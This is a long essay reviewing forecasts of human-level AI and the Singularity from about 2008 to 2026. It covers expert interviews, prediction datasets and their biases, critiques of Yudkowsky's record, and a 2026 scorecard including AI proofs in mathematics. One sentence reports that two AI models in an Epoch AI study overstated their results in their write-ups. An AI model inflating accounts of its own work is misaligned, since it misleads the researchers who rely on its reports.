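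Rodney Brooks, a leading roboticist at MIT, addressed more directly when such a machine might exist. He thought it would at least need to recognise objects as well as a two-year-old, use language as well as a four-year-old, handle things as well as a six-year-old, and understand other people as well as an eight-year-old. He thought this would require fundamental breakthroughs and might take ten years or a hundred, and he strongly suspected that it would not happen before 2030. He also expected machines to become more intelligent gradually, over generations, rather than come to life at a single moment. Brooks therefore rejected the sudden Singularity, but his range of dates is very close to the one Yudkowsky gave Aaronson a year later.

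Other researchers doubted that there was anything definite to forecast. Pat Hayes, a veteran of the field, told Alexander Kruel in an email interview that he could not predict a date for "human-level intelligence" because he did not accept the idea. He said that programs were already superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others, and that intelligence could not be measured on a single scale, as sea level can. If the phrase meant an accurate imitation of a human being, his answer was never, because it was probably close to impossible and nobody needed one. An anonymous respondent said that no existing technique seemed likely to lead to human-like intelligence, and that the field would stay stuck until somebody comparable to Newton or Einstein had a new idea.

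Nils Nilsson of Stanford, one of the founders of AI research, agreed with Hayes that intelligence has many parts, and noted that computers already outperformed people at calculus, chess and *Jeopardy!*. He therefore gave dates for a different milestone, a machine that could do about 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. This can in principle be measured, although people could still disagree about how to count the jobs.

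The advocates had never claimed to understand intelligence. The Singularity Institute agreed with the critics that AI needed new ideas, but drew a different conclusion. Someone might find a missing idea next year or not for centuries, so this premise supports Brooks's range better than Aaronson's estimate of thousands of years. But it doesn't support an early date either, and the critics were right to raise it against Kurzweil, who had predicted a specific year.

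### Slow progress

AI researchers had spent their careers watching their field fall short of its founders' hopes. David Plaisted, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, told Kruel that human-level AI always takes longer than people expect. He had long wondered why others weren't more concerned about the risks, but he wasn't worried at present because the problems of AI seemed so difficult. Peter Bentley of University College London wished that researchers were "on track to create something as clever as a frog". About two years earlier, Yudkowsky had assured Aaronson that AI had passed the level of an ant and was heading for that of a frog. When Aaronson asked how anyone could judge that, Yudkowsky laughed and said he didn't know.

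IEEE Spectrum asked well-known scientists and engineers to comment on the Singularity. Douglas Hofstadter, who built computer models of thought, doubted that it would happen in the next couple of centuries. Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, did not expect it for a long time, if ever, and said he didn't know why he felt that way. The psychologist Steven Pinker saw no reason at all to believe in it. He compared it to the domed cities and jet packs of his childhood, which people had also found easy to imagine.

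In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science at Darmstadt, attacked the claim that technological progress was speeding up. He compared his own life with his grandmother's. She was born in the 1880s and lived to see electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer. He was born in 1956 and had seen mainly the growth of information technology and better contraception. He argued that people who believed in accelerating progress had mistaken economic growth for it.

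He also gave an example of careless extrapolation. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute through an electrode or similar link to the brain, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts extrapolated from these figures that such links would be as fast as speech by 2020. But users had to concentrate hard to send each bit, and faster electronics would not change that. Engineers would first have to learn much more about how particular thoughts correspond to events in the brain.

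This argument works against Kurzweil, who did extend trends from computer chips to brain scanning and medicine, but the Singularity Institute's case did not depend on general acceleration. As a reader commented below the essay, human-level AI could arrive even if most technologies were slowing down, as long as somebody found a way to build it. Vinge, whose piece closed the issue, agreed that anyone who turns trends into outright forecasts risks embarrassment, but he still expected the Singularity by 2030.

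The advocates had a better answer to Nordmann than to Bentley. Researchers who work on vision or planning every day can see how little last year's papers achieved, so they naturally expect progress to stay slow. Yudkowsky's example of flight shows that this forecast can be wrong, since a problem may look just as hopeless until shortly before somebody solves it. But he could not show that AI was such a problem, and many technologies that looked fifty years away did take that long.

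### Mainstream researchers who expected it this century

Kruel's interviews show that a researcher could think the Singularity Institute was badly mistaken and still give a date for human-level AI that the institute would have found reasonable. He asked separate questions about human-level AI, a rapid jump to vastly superhuman intelligence, and extinction. Four of the answers are compared below.

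| Researcher | Even odds of human-level AI | Chance of vastly superhuman AI within five years of it | Chance that badly made AI causes human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nils Nilsson, Stanford | 2050, for 80% of human jobs | 90% | 0.01% this century |
| Brandon Rohrer, Sandia National Laboratories | 2052 | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Tim Finin, University of Maryland | In 100 years | 1% | 0.1% |
| Pat Hayes | Rejected the question | Zero | Zero |

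Rohrer gave a 90% chance of human-level AI by 2072, earlier than most advocates would have predicted, though he called his answers wild guesses. Nilsson gave 90% by 2100. He also thought a rapid jump to superintelligence was very likely, yet put the risk of extinction this century at one in ten thousand. Some Less Wrong readers found these estimates hard to reconcile, but they could both hold if superintelligent machines mostly do the jobs people give them.

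AI Impacts judged that most of Kruel's respondents found extinction by AI implausible. The computer scientist Michael Dyer was an exception. He was certain that humans would lose their dominance, and thought they would survive only if the robots in charge decided to keep some of them.

The best argument against a rapid jump beyond human-level AI came from a researcher who did not want to be named. Many people had worked on AI for a long time without building one human-level machine, this person wrote, so there was little reason to expect a single such machine to do better at improving itself. The usual answer is that people could copy the machine thousands of times and run it faster. Either way, the argument has no bearing on when the first human-level machine will arrive.

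### Forecasts by outsiders

Horvitz and Selman repeatedly contrasted AI scientists with futurists, science-fiction writers and the general public. IEEE Spectrum's editor similarly complained that science journalists treated the Singularity respectfully because some of its supporters had impressive achievements, usually in fields other than neuroscience or biology.

Nordmann theorized that extravagant claims escape criticism when a project combines several subjects. Scientists are quick to attack such claims in their own subject, but in a combined project each specialist has to take the others' statements on trust, and all of them would like to believe that their contributions will add up to something wonderful. Forecasts of human-level AI can escape criticism in the same way. A chip designer may suppose that neuroscientists will soon understand the brain, while the neuroscientists suppose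 that faster computers will be most of what is needed.

Calling the advocates outsiders was only partly accurate. Moravec was a distinguished roboticist, Solomonoff had attended the Dartmouth workshop, and Legg had a doctorate in machine learning theory. Nilsson looked at Less Wrong before he answered Kruel and called its goals "extremely important". But Yudkowsky had no degree and published mostly on blogs, and researchers were most likely to associate the argument with him.

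In *Aaronson on Singularity*, Hanson (2008) wrote that people could reduce their ignorance about the future of AI by studying it, but that hardly any good academics did so because most found the subject "much too silly". If he was right, scepticism was part of the reason so few academics studied the subject, and critics could not use their absence as evidence that the scepticism was correct. The advocates still lacked the detailed criticism that a larger field would have given them.

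### A distraction from real problems

Some critics thought that worrying about the Singularity was a waste of talent, no matter when it might happen. In a 2008 article, Horgan told scientists to help with the world's problems instead of indulging in "escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies". He quotes the article in *The Singularity Cult* and says that he stands by it. Nordmann wanted public debate to concentrate on technological changes already under way. Hayes was much more concerned about global warming. Aaronson suggested that before people transcended the human condition, they might bring the Enlightenment to the 98% of the world that had yet to receive it.

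Hanson replied that people do not get to choose the order in which things happen. Poverty and climate change would still matter if human-level AI arrived in fifty years, and a society that had not thought about it would be taken by surprise. He thought the possibility deserved more attention than Medicare's finances. A commenter on Aaronson's essay argued that different people can work on different problems, which Aaronson had already conceded in his third reason.

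The complaint was also exaggerated, because the Singularity Institute's budget was far too small to slow work on cancer or climate change. It would have been stronger against Kurzweil, whose books reached a huge audience and encouraged readers to expect technology to solve such problems soon.

Horvitz and Selman avoided the extreme version of the argument. They proposed research on making programs explain their reasoning and on defending against malware that learns about its victims, although they knew of no such attacks. If people should prepare for AI-driven malware before anyone has seen it, a reader could reasonably ask why they should not also prepare for human-level AI. Horvitz and Selman did not address this question, but they would probably have answered that they could already imagine in some detail how the malware would work.

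### What changed after the panel

Selman recalled in *Intelligence Explosion*, a talk on whether the idea was science or fiction, that the panel's members had favoured careful study but saw no great urgency. The warnings had come from outside AI, and the members had found them alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". About five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

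Selman's main reason was that machine perception had begun to work after more than fifty years. Researchers had developed methods for reasoning, searching and planning that needed a description of the program's surroundings, which no system could provide. Selman said that even Stanley, Thrun's self-driving car, had driven around "blind". In IEEE Spectrum in 2008, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi had proposed testing a machine for consciousness by asking it to describe a picture concisely, and had written that no program came close to passing. Once programs could see and hear, researchers could connect them to decades of work on reasoning and planning.

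Selman attributed the advance to deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. The central ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but making them work took far more data and computers several orders of magnitude more powerful. He counted this as support for Moravec's view that hardware had been holding AI back. He also said that researchers had not predicted the advance and that many had given up on neural networks. Companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu were also investing on an unprecedented scale.

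This account weakens the argument from slow progress. The panel's members had judged the pace correctly up to 2009, but some of the field's best researchers then failed to foresee a change only a few years away. It also qualifies Fisher and Severini's claim that such debates are mainly philosophical, since a technical result changed these researchers' minds. Selman did not conclude that human-level AI was imminent, because programs still lacked common sense. He borrowed an example from Etzioni: "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." A person knows at once that the table was made of Styrofoam, but no program could reliably work that out. More researchers now saw human-level AI approaching, but they had not agreed on what to do about it.

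By 2015 the public argument had grown. Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) includes a remark by Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, that people used to ask "Isn't it terrible that AI is a failure?" and now asked whether it was terrible that AI was a success. The best-known warnings still came from people outside AI research. In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, Krakovna (2015) noted that the media concentrated on Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates. She directed readers to a review by Scott Alexander that covered only prominent AI professors and industry scientists.

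Many researchers continued to dismiss the worry. In 2015 Andrew Ng, by then chief scientist at Baidu, said that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Etzioni published his poll of AAAI fellows in 2016. FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* describes a discussion in Washington where AI experts rejected the idea that people might wake up one day to find machines threatening humanity. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, told the audience that he was not predicting doom or asking anyone to stop working on AI. He objected that billions of dollars a year went into making AI more capable and very little effort went into making it safe.

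Ng's comparison to overpopulation on Mars is clever because that problem is possible and would be serious, but is plainly no reason to do anything now. People would first have to build a settlement and then fill it, and they could count the inhabitants as they arrived. Nobody had a comparable way to track progress toward human-level AI. Machine perception had just gone from hopeless to useful within about five years, which Selman and his colleagues had not expected.

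## How reliable were predictions of this kind?

Rapid progress surprised Selman and his colleagues after 2009, but for most of AI's history progress had been slower than expected. Critics usually cited Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, who wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) dates the remark to 1965 and suggests that Simon may have been wrong only about the timing, though that does not make such predictions more useful for estimating a date.

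Muehlhauser (2016), who checked many old forecasts against their original sources for Open Philanthropy, traced Simon's sentence to 1960 and doubted that Simon meant human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep the jobs where they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face. But people can have a comparative advantage in jobs that machines could also do, just as a lawyer who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one. Simon's words are therefore consistent with machines that could do everything, and if he meant that, he was wrong.

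Other pioneers were about as hopeful. In 1957 Simon expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he expected an intelligence explosion in 1978, and in 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994. Between 1959 and 1970, his predicted wait went from about 20 years to 16 and then to about 24.

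One notorious forecast was probably never made. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and other researchers accused the reporter, Brad Darrach, of inventing quotations. But Minsky had written in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

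Muehlhauser found one main wave of such promises, from 1956 to about 1973, although people often say that AI researchers have made them again and again. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions on a narrow problem. The collection of forecasts he used had only three individual predictions of human-level AI made from 1971 to 1992, all extrapolated from computing power. The early failures also came from a few people who shared the same hopes, including that a program able to play great chess would reveal how thinking works in general, so they are closer to one large mistake than to a dozen independent ones.

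The advocates could easily have learned about this record. Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued about superintelligence on the Extropians mailing list in the 1990s. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a post to that list, reproduces ten-year forecasts from 1958 because members were making so many predictions of their own.

### Ninety-five predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute tried to measure the overall record of AI predictions. They were testing evidence that their own colleagues relied on. Two researchers working for the Singularity Institute had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of them about when human-level AI would arrive.

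Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year by these rules:

- If the forecaster gave a range, he took its midpoint, rounded down.
- If the forecaster named a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- If the source reported the views of several experts, he took the median expert's date.
- If the only date was for something weaker or stronger than human-level AI, he used it without correction.

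Reducing a range to its midpoint makes a forecast easy to plot but hides how unsure the forecaster was. Ranges of 2005 to 2020 and 1990 to 2035 both become 2012. The midpoint rule can also exaggerate small differences in wording. Someone who expects AI "in about 100 years" probably means much the same thing as someone who expects it "within about 100 years", but the rule can put their predictions fifty years apart.

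The dates were scattered widely, with gaps of fifty years between experts common. Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular explanations for bad forecasts.

The Maes-Garreau law, which Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine proposed in 2007, holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. IEEE Spectrum's editor had suspected something similar of people who hoped to upload their minds. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the forecaster would die for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) put AI within five years of that date. The law also implies that older people should predict a much shorter wait than younger people, but a later check by AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and predicted wait (−0.017).

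The other explanation is that forecasters always predict AI in 15 to 25 years. A date in that range implies that their work will matter soon, but they will probably have retired before anyone can check the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala found some support for this one. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) were for AI in 16 to 25 years, as were 13 of the other 33 (39%). They called the expert figure weak evidence.

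They also found that 15 predictions whose dates had passed showed much the same pattern of waits, and suggested that newer forecasts might suffer from the same errors. This comparison is less worrying than it sounds, because the 15 failures were among the 95 and a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its wait was fairly short. A 1970 prediction that AI would arrive in 2050, for example, could not yet have failed.

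### Why experts might do badly

Armstrong and Sotala had expected poor results because of what psychologists know about expert judgement. Experts do best at tasks that they repeat often, that they can break into parts, that have an objective measure of success and, above all, that give quick feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, and can adjust. The arrival of human-level AI is a single event, and most people who predict its date get no feedback during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala thought AI forecasting clearly met only one of the conditions that help experts, which is that everybody expects some mistakes.

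Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind" from "insight". People are fairly good at predicting grind, meaning work that mainly needs time and money. Video games, for example, take plenty of creativity to make and often come out late, but seldom absurdly late. Insight is much harder to predict. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859. They thought its age hinted that a proof was not imminent, but saw no good way to estimate the date. Mathematicians at least knew exactly what they had to prove, whereas nobody could say what new ideas AI needed, if it needed any.

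A forecaster can treat human-level AI as a matter of sustained work only after showing that it needs no new insight. Armstrong and Sotala found that people who extrapolated from Moore's law often skipped this step.

Their last argument was that if experts with the same skills and experience reach opposite conclusions, those conclusions can't come from the skills and experience, so people should discount them. This goes too far, because two doctors who disagree about a diagnosis may both be more likely to be right than a passer-by. But the argument is a fair objection to citing one expert's date and ignoring the others.

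### The mislabelled column

The most striking result in Armstrong and Sotala (2012) was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that this result came from misreading a spreadsheet.

Grace noticed that Armstrong and Sotala's published data had no column for who was an expert, but did have one for how each forecaster had arrived at a date. Its eight possible entries included "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority", which seems to have meant that the prediction rested on an expert's opinion without further reasons. The "expert authority" entry appeared for 62 predictions, the same as the number of expert predictions in the paper, and the other 33 matched the number of non-expert ones. Sotala thought that this entry must have been mistaken for a label of who was an expert, and both he and Armstrong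 agreed that the finding was an error.

The paper put an expert who gave reasons in the non-expert group. Kurzweil, Moravec, Good and Rodney Brooks each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Ben Goertzel, who was building general AI, was listed as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, a reporter for Life magazine, was listed as an expert.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by what the forecasters did, with the following results.

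| Forecasters | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ a good deal, although each is small. AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to put AI 10 to 25 years away, and closely resembled futurists. Armstrong still saw a preference for that period in every group except "others".

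This shows that experts' dates differ from other people's, but nobody can yet say whose are more accurate. The wide disagreement among forecasters, the test of the Maes-Garreau law and the psychological reasons for doubt did not depend on the mislabelled column. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) had meanwhile repeated the verdict that expert judgement about AI dates is poor. It also examined five famous predictions in detail, including the plan for the Dartmouth workshop, and concluded that experts tend to be overconfident and that explicit models do better than unaided judgement. Those case studies did not depend on the faulty comparison either.

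### Who predicts, and who publishes

Grace had found the error while AI Impacts was reusing the data. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version with 65 predictions instead of 95. AI Impacts removed duplicates, results of large surveys, statements that were not about general AI, and repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years. It also added some predictions that the original search had missed.

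AI Impacts interpreted the dates differently, too. From each statement it took, where possible, the earliest year by which the forecaster implied that human-level AI would more likely than not exist. Someone who agrees that there will be AI by 2060 counts as 2060, even if that person privately expects it in 2030, so some of the dates are too late. For predictions made since 2000, the medians were:

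| Forecasters | Predictions | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

An obvious explanation for the 18-year gap between the two groups of researchers is self-selection. A student who thinks general AI is a century away will probably work on something else, so the people who choose the field already expected early success. AGI researchers might also know something that their colleagues don't. The data can't separate these explanations, but self-selection would produce a gap even if AGI researchers had no special knowledge.

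A second bias affects which opinions become public. People who expect AI in twenty years have more reason to write about it than people who expect it in two hundred, because a near date makes a more exciting article. In 1963 Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wrote that machines taking over was a problem for the distant future, if it ever came up. Shannon was at least as eminent as Simon or Minsky, but he named no year, and critics of AI's record seldom quote him. Muehlhauser found that most early AI papers gave no forecast, and thought that sceptics may have been less motivated to write one.

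AI Impacts estimated the size of this second bias by comparing public statements with surveys of similar people, who had given predictions because they were asked. About half the surveys had later dates than the statements, and the rest had roughly the same dates. Overall, the difference seemed to be around a decade. For AI researchers outside AGI, the median was 2051 in public statements and 2062 in Kruel's interviews.

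An AGI researcher's published date may thus be nearly thirty years earlier than a typical AI researcher's private estimate (2033 against 2062). These figures are rough, because the groups are tiny and Kruel's interviewees were not a random sample, but they suggest adding decades to the dates that enthusiasts publish. Even after that correction, the median is well before 2100.

The dataset is itself biased. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of its predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and Kruel's interviewees. Its compilers worked for MIRI and found the predictions that were easiest for MIRI to find. A search by machine learning researchers might have produced quite different dates, so predicting AI in about twenty years may be largely a habit of the advocates' own circle and its predecessors.

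### Should Yudkowsky's early dates count against him?

A person's record can also be used to judge that person's later forecasts. Ben Garfinkel did this in June 2022 in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, the review that called Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast a clear miss. Yudkowsky had recently written that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel worried that many people, especially newcomers, believed this mainly because Yudkowsky did. His argument was roughly this:

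1. People who cannot fully judge an argument for themselves have to consider how reliable its author has been.
2. Yudkowsky had already organised his work around dramatic beliefs that proved wrong, first that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and probably destroy humanity, and then that his small team could build superhuman AI at about the same time.
3. His new forecast was also dramatic, far from most people's views, and very confident.
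4. People should therefore give his estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is clever and has studied AI risk for a long time.

One of Yudkowsky's defenders, pointing to his youth, compared the review to digging up somebody's old school essays. Garfinkel answered that few people that young start an organisation and devote years to a prediction. The same defender thought the 2001 forecast sounded more like 70% confidence than 90%, but Yudkowsky himself gave the figure of 90% in an email that October.

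Yudkowsky's open disavowal of his early opinions is a good defence only if he also changed how he made forecasts. Otherwise, anybody could erase a bad record by apologising for it. He did change how he forecast dates, giving a much wider range in 2009. Garfinkel doubted whether Yudkowsky had become less confident in general, and could find no account of what he had learned from the failures. Another commenter found one in a 2021 essay, though it is brief and mostly written as a joke.

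The objection that Garfinkel had chosen his examples unfairly is more serious. He had called them "cherry-picked" himself, and a critic claimed to be able to write a worse list about any other leading figure in the effective altruism movement, where the argument took place. A list of mistakes doesn't show how often someone was wrong. To show that Yudkowsky was less reliable than his peers, Garfinkel would have had to search their old writings just as thoroughly. In a follow-up comment, he accepted that he should have explained how he found the examples, and that it would be fair to call his main conclusion under-supported. He still thought the examples showed a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

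Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, defended Yudkowsky on different grounds. He argued that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed track record, and that most people have cleaner records only because they never made a large claim. Garfinkel replied that original thinkers are not necessarily reliable, since the first person to take an idea seriously may have done so before the evidence justified it. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought he was valuable mainly for showing which ideas deserve attention. On that view, people can take Yudkowsky's arguments seriously without adopting his probabilities.

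Most of Garfinkel's six examples are about danger, or about how suddenly AI would improve. Only the 2001 forecast was clearly wrong about when human-level AI would arrive. That error is a strong reason to distrust any narrow range of dates from Yudkowsky, but a weak reason to reject "one to ten decades". It is an even weaker reason to doubt the longer estimates from Shulman and Hanson, who used different reasoning.

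### Wider uncertainty or later dates?

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that forecasters should greatly increase their uncertainty. Many sceptics concluded from the same history that AI always takes longer than people expect, so later dates are safer.

Until somebody builds human-level AI, only forecasts that were too early can be proved wrong, so the failures alone are not enough to show that the sceptics were right. A forecast of 2150 might be wrong by a century, but nobody can know that yet. Chess is a fairer test because a computer has already beaten the world champion. Simon predicted this thirty years too early, while most of the chess programmers polled in 1989 predicted it too late.

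Separate evidence supports moving the dates later. All six predictions in the dataset from before 1980 gave a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time (½⁶). The two biases in who predicts and who publishes also make the published dates too early. A sensible forecaster would therefore both move the dates somewhat later and spread them more widely.

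Widening the range of a forecast affects optimists and sceptics differently. Suppose that in 2010 one forecaster's median wait for human-level AI is 30 years and another's is 270. Each gives about a two-thirds chance that the true wait is within a factor of two of their median. The middle column below shows their chances of human-level AI by 2100 if their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The last column shows those chances if they widen the factor to five.

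| Median wait | Within a factor of two | Within a factor of five |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 94% | 75% |
| 270 years | 6% | 25% |

The optimist and the sceptic both become less sure of their opposing views on whether AI will arrive this century. If the optimist also adds 30 years to allow for the two biases, the median wait becomes 60 years and the chance of AI by 2100 falls to 60%. Muehlhauser and Salamon's claim about this century required a probability of only a little more than 10%.

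## Whose expectations have events up to 2026 borne out?

By December 2026, AI systems had solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics but could not yet do most people's jobs. So whether a forecast from around 2010 looks right depends on what its author meant by human-level AI. Kruel asked his interviewees about AI that was roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The Singularity Institute meant a machine that matched people in virtually all domains of interest.

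### Science, mathematics, engineering and programming

Kruel's definition is the easiest to meet, because he allowed the machine to be better at some of these subjects than at others. The evidence is strongest in mathematics. In September 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, this was the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the result shows that under the equations for moving fluids, a smooth flow can break down in a finite time, at least when a smooth outside force acts on it. OpenAI spent at least $15 million on computing, and the proof built on an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed in recent years.

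A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to *n* differs by no more than about the square root of *n* from the number expected if each whole number *x* had a 1/ln *x* chance of being prime. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent checkers had accepted it.

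Alpöge did much of the work. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that if general AI had arrived, nobody would have needed a brilliant mathematician to guide the process for months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account, in which he had the idea of combining two very different methods that worked in a simplified setting and found the right place to apply them to the real problem. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him.

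Marcus's argument is a good reason to deny that AI has met the institute's definition, but a weaker reason to deny that it has met Kruel's. Mathematicians also rely on colleagues for ideas, and very few people could have contributed what Claude did.

Mathematicians also explain their proofs, and here Claude and Alpöge did less well. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge published no readable paper. He first said the proof was over 250,000 pages long, then admitted that this was a joke and that it was about 60,000. AI proofs don't have to be this opaque. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that by October human experts had worked through an AI proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis.

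AI systems often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies.

The evidence on scientific research is more mixed, even in AI itself. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 recruited experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding program ran them. It used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. Epoch AI found much less ability when it asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended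 AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents do all the engineering on two unpublished research questions. The researchers who originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

These studies suggest that AI does best when someone has set the problem and can measure success. But Kruel asked only for AI roughly as good as humans, and most scientists never invent an important new method either. A reasonable judge could say that AI met his definition in 2026, though a stricter one would wait until models can invent methods and not just test them.

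### Most human professions

The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. It measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

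The best system, at 41.3%, still fell short on most projects. The index also covers only work that a freelancer can do on a computer, which leaves out jobs such as nursing, cooking and electrical work. AI had therefore not met Müller and Bostrom's definition by the end of 2026, though the best score had risen sixteenfold in about a year. If AI keeps improving, it may soon match people at most desk work, while physical jobs could take much longer.

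Some of Müller and Bostrom's respondents may not have thought the definition required robots, although its wording does not exclude physical work. A respondent who was thinking mainly of lawyers, accountants and programmers would consider the definition nearer to being met than one who counted every profession.

### Virtually all domains

AI is furthest from meeting the Singularity Institute's definition of human-level AI. Muehlhauser and Salamon had excluded Watson, IBM's quiz program, partly because it would be helpless in a pond. The models of 2026 are much more general than Watson and can do original mathematics, but they would also be helpless in a pond. AI doesn't yet unload the dishwasher for Aaronson either, though he thinks it has already begun to transform the world.

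### How the forecasts have done

The table compares some of the main forecasts with events up to December 2026. "Open" means the date has not passed, or the forecaster gave a probability that later events could still bear out.

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2001: 90% chance of the Singularity in 2005–2020 | Failed |
| Legg, 2011: "proto-AGI" within eight years | Failed, by two or three years |
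| Legg, 2011: human-level AGI, likeliest year 2025 | Did not happen in 2025; the forecast as a whole is open |
| Baum and colleagues' respondents, 2009: even odds that AI can pass an exam for nine-year-olds by 2030 | Met early |
| Kurzweil, 2005: a computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | Open |
| Kruel's respondents: 10% by 2025, 50% by 2035 | Open, arguably met in 2026 |
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents: 10% by 2022, 50% by 2040 | Open |
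| Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012: significant probability of human-level AI this century | Open, with much stronger support than in 2012 |
| Aaronson, 2009: a few thousand years | Untestable for now; he has abandoned it |

Legg's least-known prediction is the easiest to check. On the last day of 2011, he wrote that he expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. He meant a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned rather than programmed, that could solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. By the end of 2019, researchers had built learned systems for each of these abilities, but nobody had combined them in one system. In 2022 DeepMind, the company Legg had co-founded, presented Gato, a neural network that could play video games, describe pictures, chat and move a robot arm. It could not process sound, but later models could.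 The prediction was two or three years early, which is fairly accurate for one so specific.

Legg's forecast for human-level AGI is harder to judge because it was spread over many years. On the curve he described, 2025 was the most likely year but had only about an 8% chance, and the chance of human-level AGI by the end of 2026 was about 50%. Its absence is therefore little or no evidence against his forecast.

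Kurzweil has three years left to win his bet. Chatbots can already pass for people in short conversations, but the bet's rules require much longer interviews. Even a win might not show that human-level AI had arrived. Ng (2026) argues in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* that the traditional Turing test cannot reliably detect general AI, and proposes a new version.

The 10% dates in the surveys are almost impossible to score individually, because a forecaster who gives AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022 also gives it a 90% chance of not arriving by then. The even-odds dates will be more informative, but the earliest of them in the main surveys is Kruel's 2035. Baum and colleagues also asked about separate milestones, and their respondents expected AI to reach them slowly and in order of difficulty, ending with Nobel-level research in 2045. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis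 counts as Nobel-level research, AI reached that last milestone, with human help, nineteen years before their date.

Events cannot disprove the institute's claim about the century until 2100. The claim was vague enough to be safe, but most of its critics in 2010 still thought it was too bold. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of their debate about the intelligence explosion, reports that both men thought machine intelligence would probably arrive this century but considered the date uncertain. Events since then have made that combination of views look sensible.

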